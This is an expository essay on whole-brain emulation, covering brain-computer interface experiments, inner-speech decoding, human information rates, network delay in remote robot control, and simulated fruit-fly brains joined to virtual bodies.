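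Some of the difficulties in these experiments come from the implanted electrodes, which an emulation would not have. An array samples a few hundred sites among many millions of neurons. In *Connecting the Brain to Itself through an Emulation*, Serruya (2017) proposed joining a patient's living brain to an emulation and estimated that the link would need at least 840 neurons. He assumed that surgeons could reach about 120 of the cortex's roughly 180 areas and that seven neurons would be enough for each. He expected a good link to need thousands or tens of thousands of neurons. He also described gradual signal loss as apparently inevitable, though Card and colleagues still detected spikes on more than 90 percent of their electrodes after 19 months.

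The need for recalibration also comes partly from the implant. The relation between recorded activity and intended movement drifts from day to day, so Card and colleagues' software kept adjusting the speech decoder in the background. The cursor decoder needed about 17 minutes of calibration a day at first and about 9 after an upgrade. An emulation's neurons would keep their exact addresses in computer memory, which should remove some of this drift. But its synapses would have to change for it to learn, so a decoder that fitted it well at first might fit less well a few days later.

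Calibration also depends on knowing what the person is trying to do. Willsey's participant could see the animated hand and follow instructions, and Card's could confirm that a sentence was right. A new emulation might have no working eyes, ears or voice until someone tuned the software that supplied them. Builders could reduce this problem by recording the original person's brain activity during known movements before the scan, if the copy's activity closely matched the original's.

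A much bigger difference is that every participant had a living brain with real neuromodulators, real eyes to watch the robot or the screen, and a body that kept them alive. They also had their own reasons to act. Willsey's participant asked for extra flying time and said "I feel like we can work until 9 tonight". Fatigue affected the accuracy of Card's participant. The experiments therefore give almost no evidence about how a brain would behave without the rest of the body.

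### Learning to use an unfamiliar body

A quadcopter, a small aircraft with four rotors, has no arms or legs and can slide sideways through the air. Willsey and colleagues had their participant fly a virtual one using decoded finger movements. The thumb moved it forwards, backwards, left and right. The index and middle fingers, which moved together, took it up and down, and the ring and little fingers turned it. He could combine all of these movements at once, and the further a decoded finger moved from its neutral position, the faster the aircraft went.

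After practice sessions, he flew a complicated obstacle course 12 times in one day, averaging 222 seconds a flight. In a freer test, he flew through 28 randomly placed rings in ten minutes, which the researchers thought might challenge even an able-bodied pilot. At first he glanced at a picture of the decoded fingers a couple of times a second, but with practice he needed to look only once every few seconds and could watch the aircraft instead. He compared flying to riding a bicycle to work while thinking about something else.

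He made finger movements that he had practised for most of his life, and the software used them to control the aircraft, so he didn't have to learn to fly with a new part of his brain. When the decoder failed to keep his fingers separate, he noticed it as a problem with his fingers. He pulled down with the little finger, the others followed, and the aircraft dropped as well as turning.

Adding more finger movements also seemed to slow control only slightly. On a task with two independent movements, trials took 1.21 seconds with a decoder trained for four movements and 1.11 seconds with one trained only on the two, a difference that could be due to chance. Trials that used all four at once took longer, 1.98 seconds on average, but the time fell to 1.58 seconds in the final sessions.

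Experiments with extra body parts show something similar in people with working limbs. In *Evaluating initial usability of a hand augmentation device*, Clode, Dowdall and colleagues (2024) let 596 visitors to a science exhibition try the Third Thumb, a robotic thumb that straps to the outer side of the hand. Wearers pulled it across the palm by pressing with the right big toe, and up towards the fingers by pressing with the left. They had up to a minute to get used to it, and in the next minute 98 percent of them moved pegs or foam objects with it. Young children did worse than older ones, but having hobbies that used the hands seemed to make little difference.

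Longer use appears to change the brain. In *Robotic hand augmentation drives changes in neural hand representation*, Kieliba, Clode and colleagues trained people to use the robotic thumb in tasks such as building a tower of blocks with one hand. Participants increasingly felt that the thumb was part of their body, according to ISPR's *Robotic ‘third thumb’ use can alter brain representation of the hand* (2021). After five days, the brain's representations of their natural fingers had become harder to tell apart. Kieliba told Inverse that this was striking because the brain's representation of a hand stays stable even after amputation.

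Some effects may begin much sooner. *Emerging of new bioartificial corticospinal motor synergies using a robotic additional thumb* describes volunteers who wore a different robotic finger for a few minutes and then imagined grasping objects. When the researchers stimulated the motor cortex with magnetic pulses, they found that the pattern of signals to the hand and forearm muscles had already changed.

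These people all controlled a new device by repurposing their control of a natural body part, the toes for the extra thumb and the fingers for the quadcopter. *The neural resource allocation problem when enhancing human bodies* asks whether an extra limb must always take neural resources away from the natural ones. The condensed finger patterns suggest that it may take some from the hand, although a change in brain activity doesn't by itself mean that the hand works less well.

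In *Concurrent control of natural and robotic limbs through a tactile-encoded brain-computer interface*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid borrowing a movement. Their interface uses the P300, a brain response that appears roughly 300 milliseconds after a stimulus the person is attending to. By attending to a particular touch, a user can select a command for an extra robotic limb while moving their natural limbs as usual. This leaves the fingers and toes free, but the user selects commands one at a time rather than steering the arm continuously, and doing so takes attention they may need for something else.

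Sandberg expected an emulation to need a lot of practice with extra arms, but he also told Gizmodo that its builders could speed up the changes in its motor system. The experiments so far suggest that, for most machines, it would be easier to link the controls to movements the emulation already knows, so that bending a finger raises a drone or tilting a foot turns a wheel. A copied brain might learn that within hours, whereas nobody has shown how long a human brain would take to control an extra arm as a separate limb.

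### Which thoughts count as commands?

A person with a working mouth can think a sentence without saying it. Decoders that read from the cortex don't automatically distinguish the two. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, recorded brain activity from four people with implants while they tried to say seven short words, imagined saying them, heard them and read them silently. In the areas that responded most strongly, each word produced a similar pattern whether the person tried to say it or only imagined saying it, though the imagined pattern was weaker.

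It was still strong enough to decode. When three of the participants imagined whole sentences from a 50-word vocabulary, the software got between 14 and 33 percent of the words wrong. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, the error rate for the two who tried it was between 26 and 54 percent. Participants preferred imagining sentences to trying to speak, which takes more effort and can produce distracting noises. But a decoder trained only on attempted speech could also detect inner speech at better than chance, though nobody had designed it to.

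To find out whether this could happen with private thoughts, the researchers gave one participant a memory task. She saw three arrows, waited, and then moved a joystick in the same directions. They could decode the directions from her speech area while she waited, presumably because she was repeating something like "up, right, up" to herself. They could not do so when she had only one arrow to remember, or when she memorised the directions as a line drawing. Two other participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the numbers the software decoded tended to rise as they counted. Decoding freer thoughts, such as a favourite film quotation, produced mostly gibberish.

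Attempted and inner speech did differ in one consistent way. If μ_A is the average pattern of activity when someone tries to speak and μ_I the average when they only imagine speaking, the difference is

d = μ_A − μ_I

The researchers call this direction the "motor-intent" dimension. A decoder can measure how far new activity x lies along it by computing x · d, and a high value suggests the person is trying to speak. When the team removed this dimension from the data, their software identified the words about as well as before but confused attempted speech with imagined speech much more often. The difference between the two was present even in a man who could move only his eyes.

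A simple test of how strong the brain activity is would probably be less reliable. Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas*, scanned eight people who silently repeated syllables and found more activity in speech motor areas when participants made their inner voice louder. A decoder that treated all strong activity as speech might therefore broadcast a loud thought.

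Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. In the first, they retrained a speech decoder on both attempted and inner speech, with the inner speech labelled as silence. The decoder then ignored inner speech and decoded attempted speech as well as before, though they tested it only on recordings. The second safeguard is for people who want to communicate by inner speech. It requires the user to think a keyword before the system produces any output. One participant tried this in real time, and the software was 98.75 percent accurate in detecting whether she had thought the keyword. Card's participant spoke about 410 sentences on an average day of use. If he had needed the keyword before each one, that error rate would have meant about five mistakes a day.

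It isn't clear how a living brain keeps inner speech from reaching the mouth. Kunz and colleagues suggest that the activity may be too weak to trigger movement, that motor intent may open a gate, or that areas further along the route to the muscles may do the filtering. The answer affects how much of the nervous system an emulation needs to include. If the filtering happens below the cortex, builders who decode speech from the cortex will miss it and have to write a replacement. If they include the motor neurons for the mouth and voice box and read speech from those, the copied brain should do its own filtering, provided its stopping mechanisms survive the copying.

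## How would an emulation act over a network, and what do distance and speed change?

An emulation with working hands, eyes and a voice could act over the internet without a robot. Its builders would only have to seat it at a simulated desk and connect its keyboard, microphone and screen to the internet. It could then write software, trade shares or hire people to do things for it, much as Card's participant kept a full-time job with a cursor and a synthetic voice. How much it got done would depend on how quickly a human mind makes choices, how far away the machinery was, and how fast the emulation ran.

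### Routes out of the computer

When the emulation presses a key in its simulated office, the environment simulator identifies the letter and the exoself sends it over the network. The reply appears on the virtual screen. Sandberg and Bostrom call the environment simulator the most convenient way to connect with the outside world, and suggest that virtual objects could trigger real effects. For example, turning a virtual tap might open a valve in a real waterworks. This route requires little extra from the brain model, because a slightly clumsy finger still hits the right key.

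Builders could also bypass the simulated fingers by adding a direct neural link to the body simulator, with a decoder like the ones people with brain implants use. Sandberg and Bostrom expect such "virtual brain-computer interfaces" to have perfect clarity and no risk of side effects. The clarity is plausible, but the claim about side effects seems too optimistic. An emulation avoids the risks of surgery, but a signal written into one group of neurons will still spread to the others they connect with. The brain model also has to keep intentions separate from idle thoughts, or the link may send something the emulation was only considering.

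People have already sent a signal from a human brain, through ordinary email, to a machine that acted on it, though the process was slow. *Conscious Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans Using Non-Invasive Technologies* describes an experiment in March 2014 in which a volunteer in Thiruvananthapuram, India, used a brain–computer interface to produce 140 bits, which software emailed to Strasbourg. A program there read the email and steered a robot that delivered magnetic pulses to another volunteer's brain. The bits spelled "hola" seven times to guard against errors.

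Controlling a robot from a distant data centre is the most demanding way for an emulation to act over a network. The emulation has to handle balance, touch and vision together, and its commands have to arrive before the situation changes.

All three routes pass through the exoself. A living person can press a key without permission, but the exoself's firewall could block, delay or record anything the emulation sent, without altering its neurons. The exoself also controls how fast the emulation thinks. Anyone who broke into it could send messages in the emulation's name or show the emulation false replies.

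### How much can one mind put out?

Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that people act, perceive and think at only about 10 bits a second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Meister told The Transmitter that one can think of the rate as the number of binary decisions a person can make in a second.

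Their simplest example is a fast typist, who produces 120 words a minute. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives

I = 2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Small differences in how hard the typist strikes the keys don't count, because they don't change the text.

A direct neural link might not let people communicate much faster, because the limit may lie in the brain rather than the fingers. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solve it blindfolded. One record holder took about 5.5 seconds to study a cube that could have been in any of roughly 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he was taking in about 12 bits a second. Memory champions manage 18 with packs of cards and 5 with binary digits. Zheng and Meister list higher figures too, including 28 to 45 for reading and 39 for speech in 17 languages,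 so their figure of 10 bits a second is best read as an order of magnitude. They predict that Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants, would communicate through one at about 10 bits a second, and say he could use a telephone instead.

Card's participant, measured by the same method, produced nearly 5 bits a second at 56 words a minute. Devices worn outside the skull do much worse. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, volunteers pointed at targets at 4.8 to 6.4 bits a second with a mouse and 0.3 to 0.5 with a non-invasive interface. Pointing bits come from a different formula, so they aren't strictly comparable with the typist's. An emulation with good control of its virtual hand should be able to point as well as the volunteers did with a mouse.

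Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate", he said, though he found the argument about conscious tasks convincing. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, explains how both rates can be right. Someone solving a Rubik's cube chooses which face to turn only a few times a second. Each turn also involves grip, joint movements and corrections by touch, but the spinal cord, the cerebellum and the cube's mechanism handle those.

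The amount of data that leaves the emulation therefore depends on where engineers connect it. A text link carries only the emulation's choices. A link to the 700 muscle units of Wei and colleagues' simulated body would carry 560,000 bits a second if each unit received 100 eight-bit updates a second. That is still far less than an ordinary home connection can handle.

Jiang also points out that all the measurements come from people using natural bodies on fixed tasks, so a faster stream of inner plans could exist without anyone having measured it. The cube and card results are evidence against a much faster stream, but they don't rule it out. Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants, argues that an interface should convey the richness of sensory experience as well as the data needed to complete a task. The company has a commercial interest in high data rates, but its point is reasonable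 for an emulation, which has to see and feel as well as type.

A *speed-up factor* s is the number of seconds an emulation experiences for each second that passes outside. The emulation would still produce 10 bits in each of its own seconds, but the outside world would receive 10 × s bits per second. At a speed-up of 1,000, the typist would produce 120,000 words a minute, about the length of a long novel, and an old telephone modem could still transmit them. At the speed of the brain-sized model, which ran 120 times slower than life, the typist would produce one word a minute.

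Sensory input would be harder to supply. To an emulation at a speed-up of 1,000, video from a camera that takes 60 pictures a second would look like a slide show that changes every 17 seconds. The camera would have to take 60,000 pictures a second for the video to look normal.

A low output rate can still have a large effect, because a few words can start a lot of machinery. Approving a payment of ten million pounds takes about as many keystrokes as approving one of ten pounds. *Leverage Laws* (2026), which analyses how people work with software agents, puts the ceiling on spoken instructions at about 20 bits a second. By its analysis, communication from the agent to the person has much more room for improvement, because an agent can answer with a diagram that a person takes in at a glance. Zheng and Meister similarly suggest that paralysed people could direct an exoskeleton with a few words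 if it predicted what they were likely to want.

### How long the signals take

Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond. If a robot is d kilometres away, a command and its answer take at least d/100 milliseconds, and the emulation experiences s times as much:

felt delay = s × d/100 milliseconds

| Distance to the robot | Real round trip | Felt at a speed-up of 10 | Felt at a speed-up of 1,000 |
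|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 0.1 ms | 1 ms | 0.1 s |
| 1,000 km | 10 ms | 0.1 s | 10 s |
| 10,000 km | 100 ms | 1 s | 100 s |

Real equipment adds to these minimums. In 2001 surgeons in New York used a remotely controlled robot to remove a gallbladder from a patient in Strasbourg. The signals travelled about 14,000 kilometres there and back. Light in fibre covers that distance in 70 milliseconds, but the average delay was about 155 milliseconds.

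Distance also limits how widely engineers can spread one brain over several computers. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, so the shortest delay across a living brain is about a millisecond. Light travels 300 kilometres in that time, and Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that placing the computers any further apart would add delays the original brain didn't have. Their figure assumes light in a vacuum and an emulation running at human speed. In optical fibre the limit is nearer 200 kilometres, and for an emulation running 1,000 times faster it falls to 200 metres, so all the computers would have to be on one site.

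Conversation tolerates more delay. In *The Age of Em*, an economist's book about a society of emulations, Hanson (2016) says that emulations can meet comfortably in virtual reality if signals take less time than their reactions. He puts the limit at 15 kilometres for emulations running 1,000 times faster than people. Light covers that distance and back in a tenth of a millisecond, which they would experience as a tenth of a second.

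### What delay does to remote handling

Even short delays make people slower and less accurate. In 1993 Scott MacKenzie and Colin Ware had volunteers point at targets on a screen with a delayed cursor. A delay of 75 milliseconds made them about 16 percent slower. At 225 milliseconds they were 64 percent slower and made three times as many errors.

People change their method when the delay is longer. In the 1960s William Ferrell of MIT asked operators to handle objects with a remote arm that responded after a delay of one to about three seconds. They soon began to make a small movement, wait to see the result and then make the next. This kept them accurate, but each pause made the job take longer.

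A copied brain would presumably react to delay as the original did, so we should compare the delay it feels with the delays in these experiments. At human speed, a robot 1,000 kilometres away would be easy to use if the equipment added little delay of its own. At a speed-up of 1,000, a robot only 22.5 kilometres away would be as awkward to control as the most delayed cursor in MacKenzie and Ware's experiment. At the same speed-up, a robot 1,000 kilometres away would respond after what felt like ten seconds. The emulation would have to move and wait, because its forward model evolved to predict only fractions of a second ahead.

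An emulation running a thousand times faster than a person could still react sooner over a network. A person who sees a cup fall needs about 200 milliseconds to begin to move, so with a 10-millisecond network delay, a robot under their control would receive its command after about 210 milliseconds. The emulation needs only 0.2 milliseconds to react, so the robot would receive its command after about 10.2. The cup takes 400 milliseconds to reach the floor. The emulation's reaction would be only about 20 times faster than the person's, because the network delay is the same for both.

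The robot's movements would waste much more of the emulation's time. Suppose a job takes 100 movements, each with a second of thought and a second of motion. At human speed, with the robot 1,000 kilometres away, the job takes 201 seconds, including 1 second of signal delay. At a speed-up of 1,000, the thinking takes only 0.1 seconds, but the arm still needs 100 seconds to move, so the job takes about 101. The emulation would finish in about half the time but would experience those 101 seconds as 28 hours. The exoself could spare it most of the wait by slowing it down while the arm moved. This would also save money, because computing cost is roughly proportional to speed, as Grace explains in her account of Hanson's reasoning (*Time flies when robots rule the earth*, 2015).

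### Why fast reflexes belong in the robot

Slowing the emulation down would not help with balance, because a robot falls at the same rate however fast its controller thinks. A standing body with its centre of mass a metre above the ankles behaves roughly like an upside-down pendulum. If nothing corrects a small lean θ₀, it grows approximately as

θ(t) = θ₀e^(λt),  λ = √(g/h) ≈ 3.1 per second

where g is the acceleration of gravity and h is the height of the centre of mass. A lean of one degree becomes 1.4 degrees after a tenth of a second and about 23 degrees after a whole second. A network delay of 10 milliseconds is therefore harmless, but a connection that drops for a second would leave the robot on the floor.

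Balancing also requires information. The data rate theorem, an established result, gives the minimum rate at which a controller must receive information to stabilise an unstable system. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (2026) extends this kind of limit to cases where the theorem gives no useful answer. For the pendulum, the theorem's minimum is λ/ln 2, or about 4.5 bits a second. A body can fall sideways as well as forwards, so standing needs about 9 bits a second. If an emulation had to stand by making deliberate choices, it would have almost no capacity left for deciding where to go.

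Living animals have the same problem with delay. More and Donelan (2018), in *Scaling of sensorimotor delays in terrestrial mammals*, worked out how long the fastest leg reflex takes, from the stretch of a muscle to its peak response. In a sprinting animal of about 200 kilograms, this takes nearly as long as the foot spends on the ground. If the animal steps in a hole, that leg can't correct for it, and the animal must rely on the springiness of its body or on its other legs. Elephants also cope by running far more slowly than the trend in smaller animals would predict.

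Putting the copied spinal cord in a distant data centre would make its reflexes slower still. An arm reflex that takes 30 milliseconds in a person would take at least 40 if the robot were 1,000 kilometres away, and 130 at 10,000 kilometres. Engineers could give the robot its own balance and grip software, but this would replace some of the physical skill they copied the cord to keep. It might be better to run the copied cord inside the robot and leave only the brain in the data centre. The cord has well under one percent as many neurons as the brain, so it would need a much smaller computer.

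Engineers have used a similar division of labour in space. In 1993 a German team on the ground operated a robot arm aboard the Space Shuttle *Columbia* with a delay of about six seconds. The operators watched a computer prediction of what the arm would do, and the arm used its own sensors to make fine corrections.

### Would a fast mind suit a small body?

Hanson instead proposes shrinking the body to overcome the slowness of robot arms. He argues that a faster emulation would find a proportionally smaller body natural, so one running 1,000 times faster than a person would suit a body about a millimetre tall. Gravity would seem weaker to it, and winds stronger.

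The physics of a limb supports his rule. Muscle strength depends on cross-section, so for a limb of length L it grows as L². The turning force at the joint grows as L³, because the muscle also pulls on a longer lever. But the limb's resistance to being turned grows as L⁵, so its angular acceleration falls as 1/L², and the time it takes to swing through a given angle is proportional to L. A reach that takes a person 0.4 seconds would take a body a thousandth as long 0.4 milliseconds, which would feel like 0.4 seconds to an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a person.

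Falling follows a different rule, because the time it takes depends on the square root of height. A person who topples from standing height hits the ground in roughly 0.6 seconds. The millimetre-sized body would take about 19 milliseconds, which would feel like 19 seconds. It would also be a millionth as strong as a person, so if the original could lift 50 kilograms, it could lift 50 milligrams, about one drop of water. It couldn't pick up the cup, though it might assemble tiny machines very well.

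The animals More and Donelan studied provide a partial test. A 5,000-kilogram elephant's legs are about 100 times as long as a 5-gram shrew's. Stride time grows only as M^0.14, where M is body mass, so the elephant's stride takes about seven times as long as the shrew's, rather than the 100 times it would take if timing were proportional to leg length. The reflex delay grows as M^0.21, from about 10 milliseconds in the shrew to 180 in the elephant.

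Smaller animals move and react faster, as Hanson's argument requires, but by much less than his rule predicts. Gravity is probably the main reason, since a walking leg swings partly like a pendulum, whose period is proportional to the square root of its length. Given that square-root relationship, a millimetre-tall walker would step only about 32 times as fast as a person. For walking to feel natural to an emulation sped up 1,000 times, its body would have to be a million times shorter than a person's, or about the size of a bacterium. Hanson's proportional rule therefore looks wrong for walking, though it looks sound for reaching and gripping.

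Another advantage of a small body is that it leaves a larger share of each step for correcting a mistake. In animals, at the speed where a trot becomes a gallop, the reflex delay takes up about 25 percent of the time a shrew's foot is on the ground and about 60 percent of the time an elephant's is.

But the body would have to be electronic. About 70 percent of an animal's reflex delay comes from its muscles, which motors could replace. More and Donelan assumed, from limited data, that three delays in sensing and in passing signals between cells are the same in animals of every size, totaling 2.2 milliseconds. An emulation running 1,000 times faster than a person, and connected to living nerves and muscles, would wait more than two seconds of its own time for those three steps alone.

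## What have emulated animal brains done with simulated bodies so far?

The evidence that a copied brain can control a body comes from fruit flies and roundworms. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. A model built from a real fly's wiring partly controls the virtual fly. Two weeks later, a team at the University of Washington reported making a virtual fly walk using a model of a worm's brain.

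### A fly brain with one adjustable number

Eon's fly uses the 127,000-neuron brain model from *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne et al., 2024). The original model has about 50 million synaptic connections but no body. Researchers switch on chosen sensory neurons and see which other neurons respond.

Every neuron follows the same simple rule, which neuroscientists call *leaky integrate-and-fire*. The neuron has a voltage v that leaks back towards a resting value v₀ of −52 millivolts. Signals from other neurons push the voltage up or down. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires a spike and its voltage returns to rest. Between spikes,

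dv/dt = (g − (v − v₀))/T,  dg/dt = −g/τ

where g is the neuron's recent input, T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5. When another neuron fires, g jumps by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two. The jump is positive if the sending neuron excites others and negative if it inhibits them. With these values, a resting neuron fires if roughly 160 excitatory synapses deliver a spike to it at the same moment.

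Shiu and colleagues took almost all these numbers from earlier experiments and models. The only one they could adjust was the strength per synapse, which they set so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive MN9, a motor neuron used in feeding, to about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats through, and MN9 lifts the largest segment. Since the team had tuned the model to make sugar activate MN9, that response alone is weak evidence for the model. As a better test, the team shuffled the connection strengths at random. Sugar activated MN9 in every simulation with the real strengths, but in only 1 of 100 with shuffled strengths. Sugar on one side of the mouth also activated the MN9 on the opposite side more strongly, though nobody had tuned the model to do this. That fits the way real flies curve the proboscis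 towards food.

The model's most impressive result was an unexpected prediction. Earlier work had suggested that taste neurons with a receptor called Ir94e help attract flies to salt. In the model, these neurons instead suppressed MN9, though they could not stop it from responding to very strong sugar. The team then engineered living flies so that light would activate the same neurons, a method called *optogenetics*. Under the light, fewer flies extended the proboscis to weak sugar solution, but strong solution still triggered the response.

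Grooming provided an independent check. Flies clean their antennae when touch neurons at the base of the antennae fire, and biologists already knew which types of brain cell link those neurons to the grooming movement. When the team activated 147 touch neurons in the model, cells of each known type responded. The model also predicted that one group of touch neurons would barely activate a key grooming cell, despite having 78 synapses onto it, and recordings from living flies confirmed this.

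### What 91 percent accuracy means

Shiu and colleagues compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments and found that 91 percent were correct. They tested most of the predictions in one screen, using light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watching whether the proboscis lifted.

| | Proboscis lifted | Proboscis did not lift |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted lifting | 10 | 1 |
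| Model predicted no lifting | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types. But most neurons aren't involved in lifting the proboscis, so a model that always predicted no movement would have been right about 92. It is more impressive that 10 of the model's 11 predictions of movement were correct. Without this screen, the model's accuracy falls to 84 percent. All the predictions concerned feeding and grooming circuits, such as whether a particular neuron responds to water, so accuracy on them doesn't measure how much of a fly's behaviour the model reproduces.

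The model's mistakes show what the wiring map leaves out. No neuron in the model fires until something stimulates it, so inhibiting an idle neuron has no effect. The model therefore failed to predict the role of a cell type called Phantom, which appears to promote feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. It also failed to predict the importance of a type called Usnea, which probably works by releasing neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that the model doesn't include. The model treats neurons that release dopamine or serotonin simply as excitatory.

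Some of the successes depend on Shiu and colleagues' assumption that glutamate, a common neurotransmitter, always inhibits neurons. In flies, it can also excite them. When the researchers assumed that glutamate excites neurons instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and false positives in the light screen rose from 1 to 16 percent.

### How Eon gave the model a body

Shiu is now head of engineering at Eon Systems. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes joining his brain model to NeuroMechFly, a simulated body that other researchers had built from an X-ray scan of a fly. The body has 87 joints and moves in MuJoCo, a physics simulator.

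The two programs exchange signals every 15 milliseconds of simulated time. Software converts events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons. For example, food that touches the legs or proboscis activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates the touch neurons on the antennae. The brain model then calculates its response, and the software reads the activity of a few output neurons. DNa01 and DNa02 steer the fly, oDN1 sets its forward speed, and others start grooming or feeding. Control programs turn these signals into joint movements, and the body's new position changes what the fly senses next.

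Eon acknowledges that 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours. A real fly beats its wings about 200 times a second, so it would complete three wingbeats between exchanges.

The copied brain influences when the fly turns, slows down, grooms or eats, but it does not coordinate the six legs or keep the fly from falling over. For that, Eon slightly modified NeuroMechFly's existing walking controllers, which had learned to imitate real flies. The company compares this to predicting where a car will go from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but it also means that smooth walking is no sign of a good brain model, because the controllers can produce it even when the brain model is poor.

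### The claim of an upload

Eon claimed much more in its public announcement than in its technical account. It said it had "uploaded" a fly brain, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Eon had published code for the brain model, which was already public research, but not for the new part that connected the model to the body.

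The technical account lists many limits. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly a given neuron's activity should affect movements such as turning. The fly has a detailed model of the visual system, but Eon calls its activity somewhat "decorative" because it barely affects what the fly does. The engineers read only a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons and left out the nerve cord. Activity that should trigger an escape reaches the right neurons in the brain model, but the body has no escape movement.

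The model also largely lacks hunger, hormones and learning. A real fly's response to sugar depends on when it last ate, but little in the model could make Eon's fly lose interest after a meal. Eon concludes that its results don't prove that wiring alone can reproduce a fly's full behaviour.

Shiu told The Transmitter that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. His caution seems right, because his model treats all neurons alike except for their connections and whether they excite or inhibit other neurons, so even the brain may not meet Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum standard for an emulation. The leg controllers are not emulations, because they reproduce the movements without modeling the circuits that produce them in a real fly.

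### A worm's brain in a fly's body

To show how little lifelike movement proves, a University of Washington team connected a simulated fly body to a model of the 302-neuron nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026, *The digital sphinx*). They named the result after the mythical creature that combines parts of different animals.

The fly's body had 148 sensors that measured the angles of its legs and trunk and how fast those angles were changing. The team mixed these signals at random and fed them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, ignoring whether each neuron normally detects touch, chemicals or something else. Activity then spread through the worm's wiring to its motor neurons. An artificial neural network decoder used the motor neurons' activity to set the forces at 42 points in the fly's six legs.

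The team trained the decoder by *reinforcement learning*, rewarding it when the legs moved more like those of real flies in recordings. Wei and colleagues trained their simulated human in much the same way. The worm's connections did not change during training. Afterward, the simulated fly walked with highly realistic joint movements and leg coordination, although worms have no legs and move by wriggling. A fly uses more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons in its whole body.

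Brunton and colleagues think the worm's wiring simply provided a rich mixture of signals for the decoder to use. A simplified example shows how this can work. As the legs step, their sensors send a repeating signal into the worm network, and its neurons begin to rise and fall in the same rhythm. Suppose two of them follow cos ωt and sin ωt, so that one peaks a quarter of a cycle after the other. The decoder can add them in any proportions a and b:

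a cos ωt + b sin ωt = R cos(ωt − φ),  where R = √(a² + b²) and tan φ = b/a

By choosing a and b, this simple decoder can produce a rhythm of any size R and any timing φ, so it could give each leg its own timing from the same two neurons, whatever those neurons do in a worm. The real decoder was more complicated but just as flexible. Engineers call this approach *reservoir computing*, and the reservoir is often a network with random connections.

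### Why lifelike movement is weak evidence

Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. In the form of Bayes' rule that uses odds,

odds of a faithful copy after seeing it walk = odds before × P(walks if faithful) / P(walks if unfaithful)

Suppose, for illustration, that a faithful fly brain would walk 99 percent of the time after training and a wrong one 95 percent. The ratio is 1.04, so seeing the fly walk is very weak evidence that its brain is faithful. In Shiu and colleagues' shuffling test, MN9 responded in 100 percent of simulations with the real connection strengths and 1 percent with shuffled ones, a ratio of 100. This is strong evidence that the wiring matters for one feeding response, but it isn't evidence about the rest of the fly.

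It is less clear how much of this criticism applies to Eon. The Transmitter reports that Eon connected its parts with deep reinforcement learning, while Eon describes hand-chosen mappings and controllers trained by imitation. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus told the magazine that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. On either account, the walking is not evidence that the copied brain works. Eon's feeding and grooming have better support, because they use pathways that predicted real flies' behaviour in Shiu's earlier tests. But Eon's account includes no run with a shuffled or random brain, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the correct wiring contributed to the behaviour in the video.

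The journal *eLife* published the sphinx paper with three reviews in August 2026. The editors called the evidence for its basic claim "solid" but wanted more analysis. Brunton and colleagues said a random network would work equally well, but one reviewer pointed out that they hadn't tried one to test their explanation. The reviewer suggested replacing the worm's brain with a random network, a shuffled version of its wiring or some other simple system that changes over time.

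The other two reviewers noted that worms also move rhythmically. The worm's wiring might have supplied a real biological rhythm that the decoder adapted to legs. If so, the model would not be as meaningless as its makers claim. One reviewer doubted that the same trick would work as well for behaviour that isn't rhythmic, such as navigating by sight. This seriously limits the result, since walking may be among the easiest things to imitate. But the sphinx still shows that a model can walk like a fly without resembling a fly's brain.

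### Lifelike bodies with no copied brain

The sphinx's body comes from *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion* (Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues, 2025), in which it walked and flew without a connectome. The team built it from microscope images of a female fly. It has 67 rigid segments that can move in 102 independent ways, feet that stick to surfaces, and wings that push against simulated air. Motors move the joints in place of muscles, which the team expects to be difficult to add.

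An artificial neural network learned to control the walking body from about 64 minutes of recorded movement, and another learned to fly from about 43 seconds. Each receives a path and computes the leg or wing movements needed to follow it. On flights it had not trained on, the virtual fly typically stayed within about a quarter of a millimetre of the real fly's path, less than a tenth of its body length.

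The virtual fly did not always use the same technique as a living fly, and comparing only their paths would not have shown the differences. Real flies changed the rate of their wingbeats by up to 40 beats a second during manoeuvres, while the virtual fly changed its rate by no more than about 10. When walking, the virtual fly adjusted the stride of its front legs more in left turns than in right turns, which real flies don't do.

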